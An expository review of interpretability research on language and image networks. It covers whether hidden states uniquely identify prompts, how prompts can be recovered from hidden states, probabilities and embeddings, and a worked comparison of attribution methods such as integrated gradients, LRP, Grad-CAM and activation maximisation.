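The theorem doesn't cover ReLU because ReLU is not real-analytic. If a one-weight model gave two prompts the hidden states ReLU(w) and ReLU(2w), both would be zero whenever w is negative, so the prompts would collide for half of all starting weights. This example shows that the proof can't rule out collisions in ReLU language models, but not that they occur, because a large network has many other units whose outputs can still differ between the prompts. The smooth activation functions in most current language models, such as GELU and SiLU, are real-analytic.

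A bigger gap is between the proof and how models are trained in practice. Von Strauss notes that the proof does not cover clipping weights or gradients, or updating in low precision. Developers of large models routinely clip gradients and use low-precision arithmetic, so the theorem describes an idealised version of their models. Someone could also create a collision deliberately. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of two vocabulary entries with identical vectors, which the model could not tell apart.

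The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out that a real model's weights and activations have finite precision. Each hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers, which take up 65,536 bits at the usual 16 bits each. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible hidden states, and the model accepts prompts more than thirty times as long. Some different prompts must therefore share a last-token hidden state exactly. Nearly all prompts of that length are meaningless strings, though, and the counting argument doesn't show how to find two that collide.

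### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in existing models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, computer code and a mixed collection of text, and compared the last-token hidden states of every pair, about 5 billion in total. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last.

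Random prompts are unlikely to include the pairs that are hardest to tell apart, so they ran a tougher test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. They took the ten prompts whose hidden states were closest to those of other prompts, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. By their count, they compared more than 343 billion pairs per model and again found no collision. The total is ten times the 34 billion pairs of tokens in Gemma's vocabulary, which suggests that they compared different continuations of the same prompt. This is a good check on whether different added tokens always produce different hidden states. But it covers a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and no search of this kind can establish that collisions never occur.

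The effect of rounding depends on whether the weights or the activations are rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits and found no collisions. Von Strauss rounded the activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. This makes sense because rounding the weights produces a slightly different network whose hidden states can still take finely spaced values, while rounding the activations merges nearby hidden states directly.

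von Strauss also measured stability, by dividing the distance between two hidden states by the number of tokens in which the prompts differ. For the worst pairs, this ratio became much smaller as the prompts grew longer. Part of that may come from the division, since long prompts can differ in more places. Nikolaou and colleagues, who looked at the plain distance in GPT-2 Small, found that the minimum rose with length at first and then levelled off. Neither result points to collisions at ordinary lengths, but the worst pairs of long prompts probably leave less room for noise.

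### Recovering prompts from hidden states

The theorem guarantees that a last-token hidden state belongs to only one prompt, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find that prompt. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are around 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to try.

SipIt, the recovery algorithm that Nikolaou and colleagues published with the theorem, avoids this by requiring more information, namely the hidden states at every position of one layer. The hidden state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps this token and does the same at the second position, and so on to the end. For 20 tokens this takes at most 20 times 50,000 trials, or about a million. The algorithm uses a gradient to choose which tokens to try first, so it usually needs far fewer trials.

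The first test of SipIt used GPT-2 Small and 100 prompts of 20 tokens, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 of them random tokens. SipIt recovered all of them exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered them all, but took about 3,890 seconds. An older method that uses gradients to find prompts with a desired effect recovered none. SipIt also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights, after trying an average of less than 0.22 percent of the vocabulary at each position.

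The algorithm provably recovers the input from noisy hidden states as long as the error in each state is less than half the smallest distance between the states that two candidate tokens would produce. Larger errors can prevent recovery completely. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, reports an inverter that recovered 94 percent of GPT-2 prompts exactly from clean hidden states and none after he added a particular kind of noise. But noise also damages the model's predictions. Bell tried 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise on single hidden states, against an attacker who knew the noise distribution and had to pick the right prompt from a list. None gave both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness.

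People sometimes confuse SipIt with the theorem. Bell, for example, describes SipIt as reconstructing a prompt from a single hidden state. Nikolaou and colleagues say recovery from the last state alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work.

In July 2026, Słowikowski and Majewski studied why recovery sometimes fails. Like SipIt, their method works through the positions in order, but it chooses a real token only after it has finished adjusting its artificial input vector. It then runs the real tokens closest to that vector through the model, one at a time, until one reproduces the hidden state. With up to 2,000 candidates, they recovered 66.9 percent of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With up to 10,000, they recovered 97.5 percent of 200 prompts, their best result.

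They attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but they also doubled the search steps from 1,000 to 2,000. In a separate test with 2,000 candidates, 2,000 steps gave about 84 percent. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the extra steps seem to have helped about as much as the extra candidates. On the same 100 prompts, the two configurations recovered 73 and 96 percent, while SipIt recovered all 100 and was at least 27 times faster.

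The failures were mostly on very common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that the vectors for common words lie close together, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong word. Names, numbers and technical terms have more isolated vectors and were easier to recover. They mainly report counts, and common words have more chances to fail, so failure rates for each kind of token would be stronger evidence. If the pattern holds, the sensitive parts of a text are the easiest to recover.

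A failed recovery is also easy to detect. If running the recovered tokens forwards produces the target hidden states, the recovery is correct, because no other prompt produces those states. In this study, the accumulated mismatch for successful and failed recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude. The same check would not work on the output of the small network, because the wrong input (1, 2) also produces 6.

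These results matter most for privacy. Some services run part of a model on the user's device and send hidden states to a server, and others store hidden states for later use. Both groups of researchers conclude that hidden states deserve the same protection as the input text.

### Recovery from probabilities and embeddings

Outsiders rarely see a model's hidden states, but they may see its probabilities for the next token, and these reveal nearly as much. A language model computes a score for each token by multiplying the final hidden state h by that token's list of weights, and then rescales the scores into probabilities. For any two tokens i and j, this gives

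log p(i) − log p(j) = (w_i − w_j) · h

where w_i and w_j are the tokens' weights. Every pair of probabilities is therefore one linear equation about the hidden state. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, show that about as many probabilities as h has numbers are normally enough to determine it up to a fixed linear transformation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* sketches the corresponding extension of the injectivity theorem, from hidden states to full sets of next-token probabilities.

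Uniqueness again doesn't give a practical method. SipIt can't start from these probabilities because they correspond to the last position only. Researchers instead train a second network, called an inverter, on many prompts paired with the probabilities they produced. Morris and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, using the probabilities for a single next token. When Nazir and colleagues tested the best version of that method on Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 23.4 percent of prompts exactly. Their own inverter recovered 24.3 percent using the probabilities for one token. It recovered 51.1 percent using the probabilities at each step as the model wrote 64 tokens, probably because some parts of a prompt only affect the answer later on.

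These rates depend on the kind of prompt. The same inverter recovered 60.5 percent of requests for code but 13.0 percent of prompts from a collection of conversations. With the newer Llama 3 Instruct, a 32-step version recovered 32.6 percent of prompts similar to its training data and 5.1 percent of the conversational ones. An inverter learns what prompts usually look like as well as how to infer them from probabilities, so it can recover part of a prompt by guessing.

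The same approach works on text embeddings, which are single vectors that each summarise a whole text for purposes such as search. Słowikowski and Majewski describe a method by Morris and colleagues in which a trained network repeatedly corrects its guess at the text until the guess's embedding is close to the original text's embedding. For the embeddings in face-recognition systems, the second network produces a picture of a face. A convincing picture is weak evidence of recovery, because a network trained on faces can produce a plausible face from very little information. The recovered face also has to resemble the right person more than it resembles other people.

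*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* tested how much text a trained decoder could recover from the last-token hidden state alone. For Llama and Qwen models with around a billion parameters or fewer, it recovered about 35 percent of the tokens in 16-token texts, but only 5 to 6 percent in 512-token texts. A decoder attached to a small untrained model recovered 4.67 percent of the tokens in 512-token texts, and training the same kind of model to predict text raised this only to about 5 percent. Untrained models of two different designs gave exactly 4.67 percent, which suggests that a decoder can reach that figure by guessing common tokens.

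One of the study's models, trained specifically to reproduce its input, compressed 512 tokens into one vector and recovered 92 percent of them, so the size of the vector was not the obstacle. A new decoder, trained from scratch with that model's encoder frozen, still recovered 77 percent. The test therefore underestimates what a vector contains, but it can recover a lot of text when the vector holds it in a readable form.

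The memory study concludes that language models' embeddings contain little information about their input, while Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that hidden states lose none of it. Both can be true because they use "information" in different senses. A hidden state can identify a text even when reconstructing the text from it is infeasible. The memory study itself accepts that language models are invertible over any ordinary finite collection of texts, in the sense that each text gets its own embedding. Its low figures concern whether anyone can find the inverse with a reasonable amount of computation, which it sets at roughly a day on one modern graphics processor.

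### Does recoverability help to explain a network?

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that injectivity gives interpretability research a sound foundation, because the last-token hidden state faithfully encodes the full prompt. But injectivity can't be evidence that a network has learned anything, because the theorem already holds for random weights, before any training. A GPT-2 with random weights produces gibberish, yet its hidden states almost surely identify every prompt.

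The measurements are consistent with this. Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and found no systematic change during training in how well its hidden states separated different prompts, after adjusting for the overall size of the hidden states. In the memory study, learning to predict text hardly changed how much a decoder could recover from the last hidden state.

Injectivity also makes "present in the hidden state" a very weak claim. Suppose a prompt contains the product of two very large primes. The hidden state determines the prompt, and the prompt determines the primes, so in this sense the primes are present in the hidden state. But nobody knows a practical way to factor the product on an ordinary computer, and the model has certainly not done so.

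Nikolaou and colleagues make a more useful point about failed probes, which is that they don't fail because information is missing. That leaves other explanations, such as a probe that is too simple or was trained on too little data.

However, this point applies only to information about the text up to the hidden state's position. If a probe at the third token fails to detect something about the fifth, it fails because the information is missing. The point is also weaker for very long prompts and coarsely rounded activations, where different prompts can produce exactly the same hidden state. Finally, it concerns only the prompt, whereas researchers often want to know what a model has retained from training, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. Recovering the words "the capital of France" from a hidden state does not help with that, since an untrained model's hidden state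 would identify the same words.

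## Theory: what a gradient says about a prediction

Even a perfectly recovered input doesn't show which parts of it led to the output. If a network classifies a picture as a dog, we may want to know whether the classification depended on the dog or on the lawn behind it. An attribution method assigns a score to each input feature, usually a pixel in an image or a token in a text. Many of these methods begin with a backward pass to the input, but they use the gradient differently, so their scores mean different things.

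### The gradient as a saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started with a model that needs no explanation method. If the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't a weighted sum, but near any one image it behaves almost like one:

score(x) ≈ w · x + b

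where w is the gradient of the score at that image. They therefore took the size of each derivative as the importance of its pixel. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and they kept the largest, ignoring its sign. Drawing these numbers as a heat map over the image gives a saliency map. A bright pixel is one that needs to change very little to affect the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

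The small network from the earlier sections computes y = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). At (3, 1) its gradient is (1, 3), so a saliency map would show x2 as three times as important as x1. This is correct for small changes, but it doesn't account for x1 being three times as large as x2.

In real images, these maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, considered two explanations. The network might really depend on scattered pixels, or the gradient might fluctuate so fast that its value at any one image means little. In support of the second, they moved gradually from one image to another that looked identical to a person, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel changed a great deal on the way. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times and average the gradients:

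SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · sum of the gradients at x + noise

Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked well, and more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference.

In the small network, the gradient at (2, 1.9) is (1, 3), but raising x2 by 0.2 changes it to (2, 2), because h2 has reached zero. Averaging with noise of standard deviation 0.5, SmoothGrad gives about (1.44, 2.56), which describes the neighbourhood better than either gradient alone. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps to compare theirs with, so they judged the results by eye. They accept that the maps may look sharper for other reasons, and a sharper map is not necessarily more accurate.

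### Multiplying by the input, and saturation

In a weighted sum, a feature contributes its weight times its value. Gradient times input applies this to a network by multiplying each feature's derivative by its value. At (3, 1) the scores are 1·3 = 3 for x1 and 3·1 = 3 for x2, so each input gets half of the output of 6.

This method always gives a score of zero to a feature whose value is zero. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If the software stores black as 0, the ball will never appear on the map. They also point out that multiplying by the image can copy its edges into the map, making the map look sharper than the gradient is.

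Both of these methods can also miss a feature because of saturation, which occurs when the output has stopped responding to something that strongly affected it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

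Removing features one at a time can miss saturation too. Suppose the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) and both inputs are 1. The gradient is (0, 0). Setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1, because the other input is enough to keep it there, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. A classifier could behave like this if either the ears or the nose were enough to identify a dog.

### Integrated gradients

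Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by looking at gradients along a whole path instead of at one point. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline x′, which is an input that stands for the absence of a signal, such as a black image. The score for feature i is

(x_i − x′_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the straight line from x′ to x

where F is the network's output. In the first saturation example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. In the example with two inputs, each gets 0.5.

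In the small network, both ReLUs stay active from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the gradient is (1, 3) throughout and the scores are (3, 3), the same as for gradient times input. In practice, a program approximates the average by computing the gradient at 20 to 300 points on the line.

Sundararajan and colleagues justify the method with axioms, which are properties they think any attribution method should have:

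- Completeness: the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. A feature that the function ignores gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- Linearity: if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.
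- Symmetry: two interchangeable features with equal values, in both the input and the baseline, get equal scores.

The plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom because of saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from economics about dividing the costs of a shared project, and say it shows that only methods that integrate gradients along a path always satisfy the axioms other than symmetry. They argue that the straight line is the only single path that also preserves symmetry.

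The restriction to a single path matters because averaging over several paths can satisfy the same axioms. The Shapley value, which also comes from economics, switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages over every possible order. For the small network and a baseline of (0, 0), switching x1 first gives scores of (3, 3) and switching x2 first gives (4, 2), so the Shapley values are (3.5, 2.5). SHAP, a widely used attribution method, applies this idea. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one of these answers to the other is "somewhat subjective".

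Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turned to axioms in "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" because they couldn't find an experiment that would distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved network or an unnatural test image. The axioms only require the scores to be consistent with each other and with the total, so they don't establish that a score helps anyone predict what the network will do.

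### The choice of baseline

Integrated gradients can give very different scores for the same prediction, depending on the baseline. If the baseline for (3, 1) is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), x2 doesn't change along the path, so its score is 0. The derivative with respect to x1 is 2 until x1 reaches 1 and h2 becomes active, and 1 after that. Its average is 4/3, so x1 gets a score of 3 × 4/3 = 4. The scores add up to 6 − 2 = 4, as completeness requires.

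With a baseline of (0, 3), the scores are 4.8 for x1 and −4.8 for x2. They add up to zero because the network outputs 6 at both the baseline and the input. The negative score is correct but easy to misread. Raising x2 raises the output everywhere on this path, and x2 gets a negative score only because it falls from 3 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

Each set of scores explains a different comparison. The scores (3, 3) explain why the output is 6 rather than 0, the output at (0, 0), while (4, 0) explain why it is 6 rather than 2, the output at (0, 1). For most real inputs, nobody knows which comparison is right. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that gives an output near zero and conveys a complete absence of signal. With a black image, a seemingly natural choice for object recognition, any black pixel gets a score of exactly zero, which brings back the problem of the black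 ball. For text, they use a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any real word. They justify this by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other baselines in use, including the average of the data, samples from the training set and blurred copies of the image. They conclude that every attribution method of this kind makes assumptions, and that researchers should publish those assumptions with every heat map. This seems right, and it also applies to gradient times input, whose baseline is whatever the software stores as zero.

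### Changing the backward rule

Some methods go backwards through the same layers without computing a gradient. Most were designed for convolutional networks, a common type of image network that slides small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations showing where the filter responded. Many of these networks also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small patch of a feature map.

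The DeconvNet of Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, projects one activation back to the pixels. It sets all other activations in the layer to zero and then repeats three steps for each layer below:

1. Put each value back where the maximum was in its patch, using locations recorded during the forward pass.
2. Replace negative values with zero.
3. Apply the layer's filters in reverse.

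Simonyan and colleagues showed that DeconvNet does the same computation as an ordinary backward pass except at the ReLUs. An ordinary backward pass lets a signal through a ReLU if the ReLU's input was positive on the forward pass, whereas DeconvNet lets it through if the signal itself is positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which combines the two rules. It blocks the signal if either the ReLU's input or the signal is negative, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains.

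In the small network at (3, 1), the backward signals reaching the two ReLUs are 2 and −1. The gradient uses both, but DeconvNet and guided backpropagation discard the −1, so h2 drops out and the scores become (2, 2). These scores no longer reflect that raising x1 also raises h2, which lowers the output. DeconvNet gives (2, 2) for every input to this network, even where the output and the gradient are zero, because its ReLU rule doesn't use the forward pass. In a real convolutional network, the recorded pooling locations do depend on the image. Experiments are needed to determine how much the resulting pictures also depend on what the network has learned.

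Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, shares out the output score itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it as a way of dividing a prediction among the pixels. Its main principle, according to *What is relevant in a text document?*, is conservation, meaning that the scores in every layer add up to the output. One common rule, which appears in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, gives unit i the relevance

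R_i = sum over j of [z_ij / (sum of all z going into j, plus or minus ε)] × R_j

where z_ij is the amount that unit i adds to the sum inside unit j, R_j is the relevance of unit j in the layer above, and ε is a number that keeps the denominator away from zero.

If ε is negligible, we can trace the output of 6 back through the small network. The hidden units h1 and h2 contribute 8 and −2 to the output, so those are their shares. The 4 in h1 is the sum of 3 from x1 and 1 from x2, so x1 receives 6 of the 8 and x2 receives 2. The 2 in h2 is the sum of 3 from x1 and −1 from x2, so its share of −2 splits into −3 for x1 and 1 for x2. Each input's total is 3, which matches gradient times input. They match because, as Sarpong and Commey note, this rule reduces to gradient times input in ReLU networks without added constants.

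With constants, LRP can depend on how someone wrote the network. Sundararajan and colleagues give two formulas:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

f and g give the same output for every input, but at (3, 1) the rule above gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, so it fails implementation invariance. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad also satisfies this axiom. Someone who only cares how outputs depend on inputs should want the axiom to hold, but someone studying how each network computes its answer might want f and g to get different scores.

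### Grad-CAM

When a picture contains both a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" should differ from the map for "dog". In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that guided backpropagation and DeconvNet produced nearly identical maps for the two. Their alternative stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. They expected feature maps in that layer to respond to meaningful things, such as parts of objects, and still record their locations, which later layers lose.

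Grad-CAM first gives each feature map k a weight for class c, which is the average derivative of the class score over all positions in that feature map:

α_k = average over positions of ∂(score for c)/∂A_k

It then adds up the feature maps A_k using these weights and removes negative values:

heat map = ReLU(α_1·A_1 + α_2·A_2 + …)

Suppose two feature maps with four positions each, (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 1, 0), have weights 2 and −1. Their weighted sum is (6, −2, −1, 0). Selvaraju and colleagues set the negative values to zero because those positions probably belong to other classes, so the heat map is (6, 0, 0, 0). Without this step, the map sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class.

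The heat map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 positions in the networks used in the Grad-CAM paper. To add detail, the paper also multiplies it by a guided-backpropagation map, but that brings in the altered ReLU rule. Because Grad-CAM averages the derivatives, it gives a feature the same weight everywhere in the picture, even if the network uses that feature differently in different places.

### Sensitivity, shares and removal

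The table collects the scores for the small network at (3, 1), where the output is 6.

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| Shapley value, baseline (0, 0) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| LRP | 3 | 3 |
| DeconvNet and guided backpropagation | 2 | 2 |
| Drop in output when the input is set to 0 | 4 | 3 |

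The methods disagree about which input matters more because they measure different things, not because of an arithmetic error. The gradient ranks x2 first, several methods give a tie, and removal ranks x1 first. The gradient measures sensitivity to small changes. Integrated gradients, Shapley values and LRP divide a total into shares. Removal measures the effect of changing an input all the way to zero. In a weighted sum with no constant, shares and removal effects from a zero baseline are the same, which is probably why people so easily confuse them.

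The removal effects add up to 7, although the output is only 6. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the output by 4 if x2 stays at 1, but only by 3 if x2 is already 0. No set of shares that adds up to 6 can match both drops in the table.

Zeiler and Fergus measured the effect of hiding parts of an image by sliding a grey square over it and recording the classifier's output. Covering a Pomeranian's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian". In a picture of a car, the most active feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. A DeconvNet picture of that feature map would show what activated it, but not what the classification depended on.

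Such disagreements are common in larger models. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the two rank the features identically.

### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether these scores can be used to infer what a model would do if a feature changed. For example, a bank customer might want to know whether a higher credit score would help with a loan application. The paper's main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

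"Complete" has the same meaning as before, except that there may be several baselines, in which case the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baselines. "Linear" has a narrower meaning than in the list of axioms. Suppose a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. A linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. In such a model, the two requirements completely determine the scores:

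score for feature j = f_j(its value in the input) − average of f_j over its baseline values.

The formula uses the value of f_j at the input and at the baselines, but not its slope or shape around the input. Consider three models with a single feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Just around 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | rises |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | 0 | 1 | falls |
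| 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 0 | 1 | flat |

The feature's score is 1 in all three, so a customer who sees only the score can't tell whether to raise the feature, lower it or leave it alone. Conversely, a model that always outputs 1 behaves exactly like the third model near the input, but its score is 0.

The theorem generalises this example under two assumptions. First, the baselines must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with a simple piecewise linear function further away. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both.

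Suppose a user has to decide from the scores whether a model's output is rising or falling. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any decision rule, the probability of a correct answer for the hardest rising model and the probability for the hardest falling model add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

Integrated gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem shows that satisfying them doesn't make its scores informative about this kind of question. Some later descriptions of the theorem are inaccurate. Sarpong and Commey, for example, say it proves that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

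### Replies to the theorem

A defender of these methods can reply that the result concerns the worst case over a very large class of models, and training doesn't pick models from that class at random. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that extra knowledge about the model can help. For example, all the common methods describe a linear model correctly.

They also give some evidence that the problem occurs outside the worst case. In one simple family of polynomial models, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the direction of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They trained ten ordinary networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if raising or lowering a feature by up to 10 percent of its range would increase the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing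 in almost every case. On tabular data, such as credit applications, simpler methods including the gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to guessing, but the test concerned single pixels, and most people who look at a heat map want to know about whole regions.

Another reply is that a gradient does show how a model responds to small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough change, the gradient can perfectly distinguish models that respond to a feature from models that hardly respond. Their impossibility theorem doesn't apply to the gradient because the gradient isn't complete, meaning that its values don't have to add up to a total measured against a baseline.

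If the baseline differs from the input in only one feature, completeness makes that feature's integrated gradients score equal to the effect of the change. This is why the score of 4 for x1 from the baseline (0, 1) matches the removal effect in the table.

The most reliable alternative is to change the feature and run the network. Suppose the question is whether a feature affects the output anywhere within a certain range. We can try n random values in that range and answer yes if any of them changes the output by more than a chosen amount. This never gives a false alarm, and the probability of detecting a real effect is

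1 − (1 − q)^n

where q depends on the size of the effect, the width of the range and how steeply the model can vary. If q is 0.1, 22 runs are enough to detect the effect more than 90 percent of the time.

Testing takes a lot of computation. For ten features together, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 runs, and this number grows exponentially with the number of features. A gradient covers every feature in one backward pass, so it can be a good way to decide what to test, provided someone then does the test.

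### Defining faithfulness

Researchers often call an explanation faithful if it reflects how a model really reached its answer, but this doesn't say how to check. In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, proposed a definition that depends on a chosen set of interventions and a tolerance. An attribution method is faithful if it meets two conditions:

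- Agreement: for every intervention in the set, the change predicted from the scores differs from the actual change in the output by no more than the tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training has prepared it for the altered inputs or activations.

The prediction must come from the scores alone, without running the model on the altered input.

Whether a set of scores is faithful therefore depends on the interventions. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 and the interventions are setting x1, x2 or both to zero in the small network. The scores (3, 3) give the correct drop for x2 and for both together, but they predict a drop of 3 for x1 when the actual drop is 4. The removal effects (4, 3) are correct for each input alone, because we measured them by removing one input at a time, but they predict a drop of 7 for both together when the actual drop is 6. The gradient predicts the exact effect of raising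 x2 by 0.1, but its prediction for raising x2 to 5 is off by 2.

Madsen and colleagues say that gradient methods fail the agreement condition because people usually care about removing a feature rather than changing it slightly. This claim is too sweeping by their own definition, which a gradient can meet if the chosen interventions are small.

The validity condition deals with a real problem. If a grey square or a vector of zeros is unlike anything in the training data, the output may change because the input is strange rather than because a feature is missing. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, a company that trained its own language model by hiding tokens and having the model fill them in, so a hidden token is a familiar input for that model. The condition favours the company's model, since most language models aren't trained this way. But the definition can also be used with other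 models if the replacements occur in ordinary data, such as one name swapped for another.

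## Demonstrations: generating inputs that a network responds to

A search like the one behind the banana image builds a new input for people to look at, whereas an attribution method explains an existing one. Most evidence from such searches consists of individual pictures, which are more useful for suggesting ideas about a network than for testing them.

### How the search works

With the weights fixed, the search changes the input x to maximise

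a(x) − λ · R(x)

where a(x) is the chosen score or activation, R(x) is a penalty on implausible inputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, as ρ did in regularised inversion. This is activation maximisation, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace to work by Erhan, Bengio and others. The usual procedure is:

1. Start with random noise or a blank image.
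2. Use a forward and a backward pass to get the gradient of a(x) − λ · R(x) with respect to the input.
3. Move the input a small step along this gradient.
4. Repeat until the activation is high enough or the program has taken a set number of steps.

The small network from the earlier sections, y = 2·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), shows why the penalty is necessary. Multiplying an input by ten multiplies y by ten, so (1, 1) gives 4, (10, 10) gives 40, and no input maximizes y. In this example, the penalty is the squared length of the input, with λ = 1 and a step size of 0.1. At (0.5, 0) the gradient of y is (1, 3) and the gradient of the penalty is (1, 0), so the search moves by 0.1·(0, 3) to (0.5, 0.3), and y rises from 0.5 to 1.4. The next step leads to (0.5, 0.54), where y is 2.08. The search then approaches (1, 1), where the two gradients cancel. With λ = 0.5 it would approach (2, 2) instead,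 so the size of the input it finds depends on the researcher's choice of λ.

We can also limit the search to inputs of length 1. The best of these is about (0.71, 0.71), which gives y = 2.83. There h1 is 1.41 and h2 is zero, so the generated input doesn't show us anything about h2, the unit that lowers the output, even though h2 is active for half of all inputs. To find it, we would have to maximise h2 or minimise y, either of which leads to (0.71, −0.71). Similarly, a picture generated for "dog" can leave out everything that lowers the dog score.

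The result also depends on where the search starts. At (−1, 0), inside the wedge where y has no gradient, only the penalty changes the input. The penalty shrinks the input towards (0, 0), so the search returns a blank.

Researchers also have to choose which number to maximise. Simonyan and colleagues used the class score instead of the probability, because a search can raise a probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes. But maximising a score can raise other scores as well. For example, Nguyen and colleagues note that an image generated for "hartebeest", a kind of antelope, is likely to activate the unit for "impala" too. They favour the logarithm of the probability, which is higher for images that activate one unit more than the others. More generally, Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, observe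 that a generated input usually doesn't produce the target combination of activations. The label under such a picture therefore gives the researcher's target, which may differ from what the picture activates.

### From spelling to dumbbells

Ronald Williams described this kind of search in 1986, the year he, Rumelhart and Hinton published their work on backpropagation. In *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, he carried the error back to the input units and adjusted their activations instead of the weights. He demonstrated this on a small network that converted spelling into speech sounds. The program searched for spellings that would produce given sounds and revised them as each new sound arrived.

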